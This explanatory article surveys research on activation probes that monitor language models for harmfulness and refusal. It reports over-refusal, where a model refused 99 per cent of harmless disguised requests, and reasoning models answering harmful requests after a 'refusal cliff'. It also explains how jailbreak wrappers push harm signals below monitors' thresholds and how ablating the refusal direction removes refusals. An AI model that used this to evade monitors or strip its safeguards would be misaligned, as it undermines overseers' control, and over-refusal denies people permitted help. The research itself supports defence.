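# At which token positions and layers should activation-based safety monitors take their readings?

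## What does an activation monitor read, and what must its designer choose?

An activation monitor scores a language model's internal states, rather than its text, for signs of deception, harmful intent or refusal. A language model turns text into vectors of numbers, transforms those vectors through many layers, and turns the result back into text. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. Most safety filters instead use a second model to classify the text of the conversation.

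Developers monitor a model's activations partly because the model computes them anyway, so the only extra computation is a small classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind came to run such classifiers in production to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Developers also worry that written reasoning may become less useful to monitor. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2026) points out that future models may write reasoning that is harder to read or less faithful to what they compute, or may write none at all. Anyone who builds an activation monitor has to decide where in the computation to look, and a classifier that works well at one point can fail at another.

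### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. In the decoder-only transformer, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) names as the standard architecture of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, that vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network (the MLP) then works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. The running sum is the residual stream. If h(t, l) stands for its value at token t after layer l, then

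h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + attention output + MLP output.

h(t, l) is the token's starting vector plus everything that layers 1 to l have added. A reading is this vector at one token and one layer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that the residual stream is sensible to read because it is the only channel through which the parts of the network pass information across layers and positions.

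The number of possible readings is the number of layers multiplied by the number of tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. In a model of that size, a 500-token conversation yields 32 × 500 = 16,000 readings, or more than 65 million numbers. A typical monitor uses a small fraction of them.

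In *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a software library for running monitors on live traffic, the designer specifies the layers, the type of activation and the token positions, such as the last token of the prompt, the first token of the reply, or every token of the reply. A monitor can read the residual stream, or it can read the output of the attention heads or the MLP before the network adds that output to the stream. Most researchers use the residual stream, perhaps partly out of habit. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), classifiers for harmful intent in chemistry did best on attention and MLP outputs, and the residual stream was often the weakest of the three sites.

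### What a token's activations can depend on

An attention head at token t forms a query vector from that token and compares it with a key vector from each candidate token s. The better the match, the more weight the head gives to s:

weight of s ∝ exp(query(t) · key(s) / √d) if s ≤ t, and 0 if s > t,

where d is the length of the vectors. The head then adds up the candidates' value vectors in proportion to their weights. The zero for later tokens makes the attention causal, and much of what a monitor can and cannot do follows from it.

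A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a reading from the middle of a request cannot reflect how the request ends. If a later sentence changes the meaning of an earlier one, the change shows up only in the activations of the later tokens.

Because old activations never change, servers can store the keys and values of every past token in a key–value cache and reuse them for each new token. Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, checked this by saving the cache for a document, reloading it and letting the model continue. All 24 generated tokens matched those from a run that processed the document from scratch.

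The cache has two limits that matter for monitoring. First, attention in layer l reads the output of layer l−1, so later tokens can use one token's layer-20 output only from layer 21 upward, unless the model writes it out as text. Second, servers short of memory may delete cache entries. *DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that keep only 5 or 10 per cent of the cache. After such a deletion, a monitor may have recorded something at an early token that later tokens can no longer look up directly.

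### From the prompt to the reply

A model handles a conversation in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt, fills the cache, and uses the final position to choose the first token of the reply. It then generates the rest of the reply one token at a time, feeding each new token back in as input.

The final position of the prompt rarely holds a word that the user typed. Chat models receive a conversation as one long string, in which a chat template inserts special tokens to separate the speakers (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes these templates in detail). A marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn may all sit between the user's question mark and the model's first word. These template tokens are the same in every conversation, so any difference between two readings at the same template token comes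 from the context before it. *COSMIC* (2025) searches for directions in activation space associated with refusal at the last five template tokens, at every layer. The rationale is that activations there carry less of the request's particular content and line up with the computation of the first word of the reply.

The last prompt token is also the only prompt position with access to the entire prompt, which makes it an obvious place to read. But the vector at that position contains only the information that the attention heads have brought over, and in the 32-layer model above it has 4,096 numbers, however long the prompt is.

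*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) examines reasoning models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Olmo and Phi families, which write a block of reasoning between control tokens before answering. In these models, the last prompt token comes just before the reasoning and may be far from the answer.

### Probes, thresholds and error rates

The classifier that scores a reading is a probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes to study image-recognition networks and likened them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. A linear probe computes

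score = sigmoid(w · h(t, l) + b).

Here w is a vector of the same length as the reading h, and b is a single number. The product w · h measures how far the reading points in the direction w, and the sigmoid function converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers collect labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, run the model on each, and record the reading at the chosen place. They then adjust w and b to fit the scores to the labels as closely as possible, without changing the model. A simpler method sets w to the average harmful reading minus the average harmless one. A monitor that uses several tokens must also combine their readings or scores into one, for example by taking the average or maximum.

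Khatri trained probes to detect toxic comments in GPT-2, which is old and tiny by current standards, with a dataset of 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic. Each probe read the last prompt token at one of five layers. On comments held back from training, the probability that a probe scored a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one was 0.82 at the lowest layer and between 0.84 and 0.85 at the other four. With 300 test comments, the differences among those four are within sampling error, so the experiment does not show which layer is best. Khatri then used the layer-6 probe as a live guard with a threshold of 0.5. A friendly remark about a recipe scored 0.025, and the model continued. An insult scored 0.991, and generation stopped after one token because the probe had already scored the prompt by the end of prefill.

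The probability in that example is the AUROC, the usual summary of a probe's quality, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a working monitor uses only one, so its designer has to trade the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases the monitor flags) against recall (the share of harmful cases it catches). Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare among real requests.

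AUROC can be high while recall at a tolerable false-positive rate is poor. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports a text-based safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught 30 per cent of harmful prompts at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of harmless ones. Two ways of fitting a linear direction to the same activations differed by only 0.007 in AUROC, but at that false-positive rate one caught 80 per cent of harmful prompts and the other 71 per cent. It matters just as much whether false positives are counted per conversation or per token. A monitor that flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations may be usable, but one that flags 1 per cent of harmless tokens will raise about five alerts per harmless 500-token reply.

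A probe trained on labelled contrasts can also learn a difference other than the intended one. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts in one standard collection all ended in a full stop, while the harmless prompts in another mostly did not. A classifier could have separated them almost perfectly by punctuation alone, so Llorente-Saguer removed it from both.

Even with clean data, what a probe learns depends on where it reads. Llorente-Saguer fitted two harmfulness directions, which separate harmful from harmless requests, at the same layer. One was fitted to the maximum over the prompt's tokens and the other to the last template token. The directions were 73 degrees apart, yet each still separated the classes well on the other's readings, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99. High accuracy at two places is therefore weak evidence that two probes have learned the same direction.

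### Three jobs for a monitor

Before choosing where to take readings, a designer must decide what the labels describe. Suppose a user asks for a convincing phishing email and the model declines. A monitor that classifies the request should raise an alert. One that classifies the reply so far should not, because the reply is harmless. One that forecasts the reply should predict a refusal before the first word. All three can be correct about the same conversation, and a good score on one task is not evidence that a monitor will do well at another.

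The jobs also differ in when the evidence arrives. Kramár and colleagues judge only requests, so their monitor has everything it needs once the model has processed the prompt, and it can act before the user sees any of the reply. A monitor that judges replies has to score them as they are generated, when the user may already have seen part of the text. Stopping a reply also takes time. Khatri warns that on a server that processes many conversations together, at least one more token usually appears after the one that triggered the alarm.

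A probe that forecasts a model's behavior must be trained on labels taken from the finished output. Ri and colleagues let each model finish, had four safety classifiers vote on whether the final answer was a refusal, and trained a probe to predict that vote from activations at the first token of the reasoning. The probe reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.95 across four models. Because it takes its reading before the answer exists, its success depends on how much of the outcome is already determined, or at least predictable, at that token.

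### Three claims about a reading

Saying that a successful probe has found what the model "thinks" or "has decided" conflates three claims of increasing strength. Information is decodable at some place if a probe can recover it from the activations there. It is predictive if an observer can use it to predict what the model will do in new cases. It is causally used if changing it at that place changes what the model does.

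Information that a monitor can decode may not predict the behaviour one might expect. Llorente-Saguer tested models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, which separates requests a model refuses from those it answers. Harmful and harmless prompts remained as easy to tell apart as in the original models, to within 0.003 AUROC, so a high harmfulness score in such a modified model is a poor guide to whether it will refuse.

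Prediction may depend less on the model's private computation than it seems. Oldfield and colleagues trained monitors to detect when a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction planted in a tool's output. The monitors were small sets of added weights that could read the whole cache, so a bad choice of token or layer could not explain a poor result. They also reran the same conversations with the wording, formatting or system prompt altered, and trained separate monitors on the reruns to predict what had happened in the original. Monitors with the original activations did better in every comparison, but beat the best rerun-based monitor by at most 0.014 AUROC. Most of what they predicted could be recovered from the content of the conversation and a copy of the model. The advantage could be larger when paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's behaviour, which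 is where one would expect the original run to matter.

Causal use, meaning that the model itself uses the information a probe reads, is the hardest claim to establish, and the probe's accuracy alone cannot show it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, called the disconnect between a probe and the model it reads a main limitation of the method. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a probe for truth at the last prompt token of layer 20. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, to rank features by how strongly the probe weighted them and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

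They then removed features to see how the answers changed. Removing 16 of the shared features flipped 13 per cent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. But removing the probe-only features moved the probe's own score about five times as much as removing the shared ones, so the probe was partly reading features that made little difference to the answer. This is one model on one narrow task, and the probe-only features did affect some answers, but the result shows that an accurate probe can be a poor guide to what drives behaviour.

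Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that when researchers disable one component, later ones can partly compensate, so a small effect does not necessarily mean that the component was idle.

How much a designer must prove depends on the monitor's job. If the monitor judges requests, it is enough to show that harmfulness can be decoded from the activations, as long as this holds on real traffic as well as test data. If it makes forecasts, they must be predictive on conversations outside the probe's training data. The designer must show that the model causally uses the decoded information in order to claim that a reading shows the model's own decision, or to change the model's behaviour by editing the activations at that place.

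## What does a reading at the end of the prompt show, and what does it miss?

Most of what researchers know about readings at the end of the prompt comes from work on refusal. If a model is about to refuse a request, its activations at the template tokens just before the reply should contain some sign of that.

### How researchers choose a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out a method that researchers still use. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open-weight chat models. At every template token and layer, they subtracted the average harmless reading from the average harmful one to get a direction.

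A model with five template tokens and 32 layers yields 160 candidate directions. Many of them would probably separate the two kinds of instruction well, so accuracy is a poor way to choose among them. Arditi and colleagues instead edited the activations along each candidate, measured how refusal changed, and used the results to choose.

They made two kinds of edit. Ablation removes a direction r from every token at every layer, replacing each activation h with h − (r̂ · h) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. Addition puts r into the residual stream at every token, at the layer r came from. Generating full replies for every candidate direction would have been slow, so they instead summed the model's first-token probabilities for tokens that usually open a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot".

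The direction selected was the one whose ablation most reduced this refusal probability on a validation set of 32 harmful instructions, provided it met three conditions. Adding the direction had to make the model refuse harmless instructions, and ablating it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions almost unchanged. The direction also had to come from the first 80 per cent of the layers, because one close to the output might only raise the probability of the word "I".

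In nine of the 13 models, the procedure selected the last prompt token. In Gemma 2B it selected the second from last, and in Yi 6B and both Llama-3 models the fifth from last. In Llama-3's template, the fifth-from-last token marks the end of the user's turn, directly after the request. The chosen layers ranged from about a quarter of the way through the model (layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B) to more than three quarters (layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B).

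Du, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the search in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. In three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the procedure always selected layer 11, but it chose the fourth-from-last token in the base model, the second-from-last after supervised fine-tuning, and the last in the finished chat model. The base model has no chat template of its own, so Du and colleagues had to write one, which makes its token position hard to compare with the others. In the chat versions of Qwen1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B, the procedure selected the last prompt token, at layer 13 in Qwen and layer 23 in Gemma. With validation sets as small as 32 instructions, some of these choices may have been near-ties, so a shift of one or two tokens is weak evidence of a real difference between models.

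The refusal direction also changes with training. Du and colleagues found that ablating the Llama chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 1 per cent, while ablating the base model's direction from the same chat model left them at 95 per cent. A designer who retrains a model will therefore probably need to refit its refusal monitor.

This procedure finds the place where an edit controls refusal best. It doesn't measure where a classifier makes the fewest mistakes, which is what a monitor's designer wants to know.

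### Harmfulness at the end of the request, refusal just after it

Chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so a direction fitted to ordinary examples could track harmfulness, refusal, or a mixture of the two. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their "refusal direction" might actually represent harm or danger.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two properties in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. In an online post about the work, they say they started from the observation that chat models refuse far fewer harmful instructions when someone removes the template tokens after the instruction. The last instruction token and the last template token both have access to the entire request, so something relevant to refusal must happen in the few tokens between them.

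The researchers compared readings at the two positions. At each one, they formed one cluster of readings from harmful instructions the model refused and another from harmless instructions it accepted. They then took readings from harmful instructions the model accepted and harmless ones it refused, and checked which cluster each was closer to.

Readings at the last token of the instruction grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful instruction fell near the other harmful ones even if the model went on to answer it. At the last template token, a harmful instruction that the model answered instead fell near the harmless ones it accepted. Zhao and colleagues also tried other nearby tokens, but only the last token of the instruction showed the harmfulness pattern.

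Moving the reading by a few tokens can thus reverse a monitor's verdict. If a model is about to comply with a harmful request, a classifier that follows these clusters would flag the request at its own last token but pass it at the last prompt token. The last prompt token is the better place to forecast a refusal, but a monitor that reads there to detect harmful requests would miss exactly the ones the model fails to refuse.

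Clusters show only that information can be decoded, so Zhao and colleagues also steered the models. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction. In Llama 2, they measured a cosine of about 0.1 between this direction and the refusal direction, so the two are nearly perpendicular. But adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone could not distinguish the two directions.

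They therefore designed a test in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would produce different answers. After the request, they added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For a harmless request, such as how to bake a cake, a model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", which in this test means calling the request harmless. The refusal direction seems to push the model towards words of refusal, whatever they mean in context.

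One reader of the online post objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining a request. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction's effect may be shallow, and said it is an open question whether models also represent the broader idea of declining to answer. The name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect on the output, and a monitor that reads it measures the model's tendency to begin its responses in certain ways.

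Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Zhao and colleagues used this to build a detector from the harmfulness clusters. In Qwen2, it correctly classified 75 per cent of harmful requests that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify text.

Later work complicates this result. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks can suppress the harmfulness direction as well as the refusal direction before the model writes anything. The steering evidence is also mixed. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used a version of the harm question and found that adding a harm direction reversed 33 per cent of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23 per cent in a first run but none in a stricter run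 that compared the direction with random directions of equal strength.

Another weakness of the instruction's last token is that it differs from prompt to prompt. It may be a full stop, a question mark or an ordinary word, and which one it is affects the reading. In 71 of the 75 training runs in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the token that ended the instruction largely explained the score along the harmfulness direction. Llorente-Saguer encountered the same problem with full stops, and template tokens avoid it. Designers who read the end of the instruction should balance the endings across harmful and harmless examples, or subtract the average reading for each ending before fitting a probe.

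### The narrow channel where the reply begins

Template tokens have a different limitation. Reblitz-Richardson measured how varied the readings are at the control token where the chat template hands over to the model's reply. The measure was the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions share the variation in a set of readings. To compute it, a researcher collects readings from many texts at one token and layer, finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary (the principal components), and records the variance λ along each:

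participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + …).

If the readings vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. If nearly all the variation lies along one direction, the ratio is close to 1.

Halfway up the network, the ratio at the control token was 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B and 14.7 in OLMo-3-7B. (The GPT-OSS figure comes from readings rescaled to give every dimension the same variance; the raw figure was 9.4.) Reblitz-Richardson's headline figure for content tokens is more than 33, though the detailed measurements in the three models other than GPT-OSS were 42 to 97 at the last content token and 27 to 40 for readings averaged over all the content tokens. Some of the difference between control and content tokens is probably trivial, since a token that is the same in every prompt lacks the variety that different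 words produce.

A token with a low participation ratio can still hold useful information. The ratio describes where most of the variance lies, but a probe can pick up a signal in a direction that contributes almost nothing to that variance. In OLMo-3, for example, the refusal direction separates the requests the model refuses from those it answers, even though its variance at the control token ranks in the lowest tenth among comparable random directions.

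A narrow channel does undermine a common kind of geometric argument. Reblitz-Richardson found three directions for moral content by comparing morally loaded texts with neutral ones. To test whether refusal draws on a model's representation of right and wrong, a researcher might compute how much of the refusal direction's length lies within the space those three directions span. If the readings varied equally in 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would score about √(3/4096), or 0.03, and anything much higher would be informative. With 14.7 effective dimensions, a random direction is expected to score about √(3/14.7), or 0.45.

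Reblitz-Richardson checked this with three known moral directions, each of which should score high against the other two. At OLMo-3's control token they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions with the same pattern of variance. When known moral directions can't be distinguished from random ones, a low score for refusal doesn't show that refusal is unrelated to morality. Reblitz-Richardson therefore rejects such tests wherever the participation ratio is below 30. GPT-OSS is a partial exception, because the known moral directions scored 0.53 there and the random ones 0.48.

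A companion paper, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), documents six ways in which measurements of a model's internals can fail but still return a plausible number. Its first recommendation is to test every measurement on cases where the answer is known before using it on cases where it isn't.

Researchers can still soundly compare two directions if they fit both at the control token and compute the random baseline there too. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction with a judgement direction, which separates the moments before the model approves of an action from those before it disapproves. The cosine between the two directions was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen. The 95th percentiles for random pairs were 0.41, 0.51 and 0.42, so there was no detectable overlap in any of the three models. The result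 for Qwen is the weakest because it depends on how the readings are rescaled.

A designer can still train and test a probe at the control token and interpret its error rates on new examples as usual. But if a direction found at content tokens barely appears at the control token, that doesn't show that the model has dropped that content.

### What refusal depends on

Reblitz-Richardson used an interchange test to study which information the refusal signal depends on, because geometry could not show this. The test uses pairs of requests with similar wording and opposite intent, such as planning to embezzle an employer's money and planning to manage it honestly. The researcher runs both requests, copies activations from one run into the other, and measures how far the refusal signal at the control token shifts. Copying only chosen directions shows how much of the shift those directions account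 for.

In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson used 42 such pairs and restricted the copy to the 1, 3, 8 and then 16 directions that carry the most moral content. The restricted copies reproduced 5, 46, 59 and 66 per cent of the full effect on the moral-judgement signal. They reproduced 3, 27, 22 and 24 per cent of the full effect on the refusal signal, with no increase beyond three directions. A copy restricted to one harm direction reproduced 33 per cent of the refusal effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a cue for harm and makes little use of the rest of the model's moral content.

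That conclusion is reasonable, but if the harm direction accounts for a third of the shift, most of what moves the refusal signal between paired requests remains unidentified. The numbers are also uncertain. In a direct comparison between refusal and judgement, the confidence interval for the difference included zero, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be needed to settle it. The test also tracks an internal signal rather than actual refusals, and OLMo-3 refused only about 17 per cent of even the most serious requests in a related set.

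The other models behaved differently:

- In Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 12, the moral directions reproduced 85 per cent of the effect on refusal and 79 per cent of the effect on judgement. The harm direction alone reproduced 59 per cent. Refusal in this model seems to draw on moral content broadly.
- In Qwen2.5-7B, the moral directions reproduced 54 per cent of the effect on refusal and the harm direction 38 per cent. With only 19 usable pairs, Reblitz-Richardson could not say whether Qwen is closer to Llama or to OLMo.
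- For GPT-OSS-20B there was no interchange test. Its refusal direction lies close to its harm direction, but that is a correlation, and at the end of the instruction it is almost automatic, because overlapping sets of examples define both directions.

Llama's decision also appears to be settled at an earlier layer than OLMo-3's. At layers 8, 12 and 14, copying in activations from the harmless request lowered Llama's refusal signal. At layer 16 it no longer did, although copying in harmful content still raised the signal. In OLMo-3, the signal still responded to harmless content at layer 16. A reading at the same token and layer can therefore come before the decision in one model and after it in another.

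The same score on the refusal signal can therefore mean different things in different models. A low score in OLMo-3 may reflect the absence of one fairly specific cue, while the score in Llama depends on a wider range of moral content.

### Requests wrapped in other text

The experiments so far mostly use short, direct requests. People trying to misuse a model often surround the request with other text, and the activations at the last prompt token then have to encode all of it. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, measured how much worse a monitor performs in that situation.

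Doda tested probes in the style of SafeSwitch, a system that reads the last prompt token and turns on a second component, which steers the model towards refusal, only if the probe flags the prompt. The probes for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B were trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, they detected about 95 per cent of plain harmful requests from a collection not used in training. When Doda placed the same requests inside standard jailbreak templates, detection fell to 87 per cent in Mistral, 72 per cent in Llama and 64 per cent in OLMo.

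A lower threshold would catch more of the wrapped requests, but the probes already raised too many false alarms. They flagged 23 to 36 per cent of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so the rate on ordinary traffic would presumably be lower, but there is still little room to lower the threshold.

Unfamiliar data was not the main reason the probes missed wrapped requests, because the same probes caught at least 96 per cent of the plain requests in two other collections. Probe size did not fully explain the misses either. Each probe first compresses the reading to 64 numbers. When Doda raised that to 1,024, detection of wrapped requests rose from 72 to 78 per cent in Llama, barely changed in Mistral, and fell from 64 to 56 per cent in OLMo.

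The wrapped requests that the probe missed did differ from ordinary harmless prompts at the last prompt token, but mostly in ways the probe had never learned to use. The probe compresses each reading from 4,096 dimensions to 64, so it can't detect differences outside the part of the space it responds to. Doda took the average difference between the missed requests and harmless prompts, and computed how much of it, as a share of squared length, fell within that part. The share was 2.4 to 3.5 per cent, compared with 9 to 12.6 per cent for the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts. A random direction would have about 1.6 per cent (64/4,096).

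#### High scores at earlier tokens

Doda next applied the same probes to every token of the prompt. In 35 to 55 per cent of the missed cases, depending on the model, the original request appeared word for word inside the wrapped prompt. In all of these, the probe's score rose above the threshold somewhere within the request and fell below it by the prompt's last token. In Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token.

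Causal attention partly explains why a reading at the end of the prompt can miss evidence of harm. Text after a request can change the reading at the final token but not the readings within the request. Doda infers that the evidence is present earlier in the prompt but that the probe can no longer detect it at the end.

Scoring every token and keeping the maximum caught every wrapped request in all three models, but it also flagged every harmless prompt in XSTest. In Llama, the highest token score averaged 0.998 for both the harmless prompts and the hidden harmful requests.

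That failure also weakens the evidence for the inference. If some token in every harmless prompt crosses the threshold, a high score within a harmful request is not good evidence that the probe has detected the harm. The probes were trained on last prompt tokens, where readings are unusually uniform, and there is no reason to expect their scores to mean the same thing at ordinary words. The two averages are also not strictly comparable, because one covers the whole prompt and the other only the request. A better test would score harmless requests hidden inside the same templates, or use a probe trained on content tokens.

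#### A model of the whole trajectory

Doda then tried to use the sequence of readings as a whole. The method has three steps:

1. Principal component analysis compresses each token's reading to the 64 directions that vary most across plain training prompts.
2. A hidden Markov model learns what a typical sequence of these readings looks like for harmful prompts, and a separate one does the same for harmless prompts. A hidden Markov model assumes that each token is in one of a few unobserved states (here two), that each state produces its own typical range of readings, and that the sequence moves between states with fixed probabilities. From these it can compute how probable any given sequence is.
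3. For a new prompt, the monitor compares the two models by their likelihoods.

With z₁, …, z_T as the compressed readings of the T tokens in the user's message, the score is

s = (1/T) × [log p_harmful(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z₁, …, z_T)].

A positive score means the sequence looks more like the harmful training prompts. Dividing by T keeps prompts from getting extreme scores just because they are long. Doda set the threshold using only the plain training data, with no wrapped requests. The table shows the share of prompts each method flagged.

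| Model | Last-token probe, wrapped harmful | Trajectory model, wrapped harmful | Last-token probe, harmless (XSTest) | Trajectory model, harmless (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The trajectory model caught 236 of the 250 wrapped requests that the original probe missed on Llama, 106 of 118 on Mistral and 310 of 328 on OLMo. It also raised fewer false alarms. Changing the original probe's threshold could not have both caught more requests and reduced false alarms.

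Those are large gains, but the experiment does not show that they come from following the sequence, because the trajectory model also uses a different set of 64 directions. In Mistral and OLMo, these capture 29 and 34 per cent of the difference between missed requests and harmless prompts, compared with 2 or 3 per cent for the original probe. A classifier that used the new directions at the last token alone might recover some of the misses, and so might a simple average over tokens, but Doda tested neither. Length may also play a small part, since longer harmless prompts tended to score higher in every model, most clearly in OLMo. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool and does not recommend deploying it, partly because nobody has tested it against attackers who know how it works.

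The largest gap is that the harmless XSTest prompts are plain, while the harmful prompts the monitor had to catch were wrapped. A detector that responded to the wrapping and ignored the request inside would do very well on this comparison.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that such a comparison can mislead. They sent models harmful requests and harmless ones on matching topics, first in plain text and then in a disguised format. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92 per cent of the harmful requests and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. In the disguised format, it refused 99 per cent of both. Someone who tested only the harmful requests would have concluded that the model had become safer, even though its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. The same control would work for activation monitors. Testers could put harmless requests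 inside the same templates and count how many the monitor flags.

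## How do refusal and harmfulness signals change while a model reasons?

A reasoning model writes hundreds or thousands of tokens between the end of the prompt and the start of its answer, and a monitor can take a reading at each one. The same probe can score a conversation high in the middle of the reasoning and low at the end. One research group found that a refusal signal drops sharply just before the answer, and another found a sharp drop at the first token of the reasoning.

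### A fall just before the answer

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each model to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused (positive examples) from harmless conversations (negative examples). They trained it on last-layer readings at the final token of sequences containing the prompt, the reasoning, and the template tokens that close the reasoning. The probe classified more than 95 per cent of the validation examples correctly. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, and called its output, a number between 0 and 1, the refusal score.

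In models that often answer harmful requests, the score rises gradually, levels off about as high as in models that refuse reliably, and then drops abruptly at the last few tokens, where the template closes the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. It appears in R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Llama-8B, two small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the output of its much larger R1. The cliff is steeper in deeper layers. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models show little or no cliff, and their scores may rise as the reasoning ends.

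In a model with a cliff, a monitor that reads the middle of the reasoning would forecast a refusal, while one that reads a few tokens before the answer would forecast compliance. The later forecast is better. The plateau is harder to interpret because, in the probe's training data, every refused request was harmful and every answered one was harmless. The probe could therefore have learned to detect harmfulness, which Zhao and colleagues showed does not always coincide with refusal. Yin and colleagues also trained the probe at a single position, so its scores may not mean the same thing at ordinary words in the reasoning. The plateau may show only that the activations still encode the harmfulness of the request. The cliff is better evidence of a change in refusal because it occurs where the probe learned to tell refusals from answers.

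Yin and colleagues also looked for the cause of the cliff. They ran the probe on each attention head's output separately and found a small set of heads that lowered the score. Switching off 3 per cent of the heads cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10 per cent, from a little over 30 per cent on one standard test. These heads therefore affect behaviour, but the edit changes their output throughout the sequence, so it does not show that the effect arises at the closing tokens.

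Yin and colleagues stopped the reasoning at various points and inserted the closing tokens, which forced the model to answer at once. With less reasoning, the cliff was smaller and the models refused more often. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect from switching Qwen3's reasoning on and off for 2,000 harmful queries. With reasoning on, the share of harmful answers rose from 35.4 to 41.4 per cent in the 8B model, from 32.3 to 35.6 per cent in the 14B model, and from 30.9 to 41.5 per cent in the 32B model. Qwen3-Thinking has little or no cliff, so the lack of a cliff is not good evidence that reasoning leaves a model's safety unchanged.

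### A drop at the first token of the reasoning

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared R1 models with ordinary chat models from the same families. In each chat model, they looked for the attention heads that most influence whether a reply opens with "I", as in "I'm sorry", or with "Sure". They then disabled those heads, measured how the activations changed at each layer, and derived a refusal vector v(l) for every layer l. Their signal is the average projection over all L layers:

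S(t) = (1/L) × [h(t, 1) · v(1) + … + h(t, L) · v(L)].

While the models process a harmful prompt, the projections in the R1 models stay fairly close to those in the chat models. At the first generated token, the projections drop sharply in the R1 models but stay high in the chat models. Yang and colleagues measured how much this gap widens at that token, as a percentage of the average size of the projections. Across 100 harmful prompts, it widened by 189 per cent for R1-Llama-8B, 100 per cent for R1-Qwen-14B, and only 20 per cent for R1-Qwen-7B.

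What happens at that token affects the answer. When Yang and colleagues forced the reasoning to begin with the word "Safety", the share of harmful answers on one test fell from 37 to 4 per cent in R1-Llama-8B and from 49 to 20 per cent in R1-Qwen-7B. Adding the refusal vectors to the activations at only the first token lowered the rates to 7 and 15 per cent, respectively.

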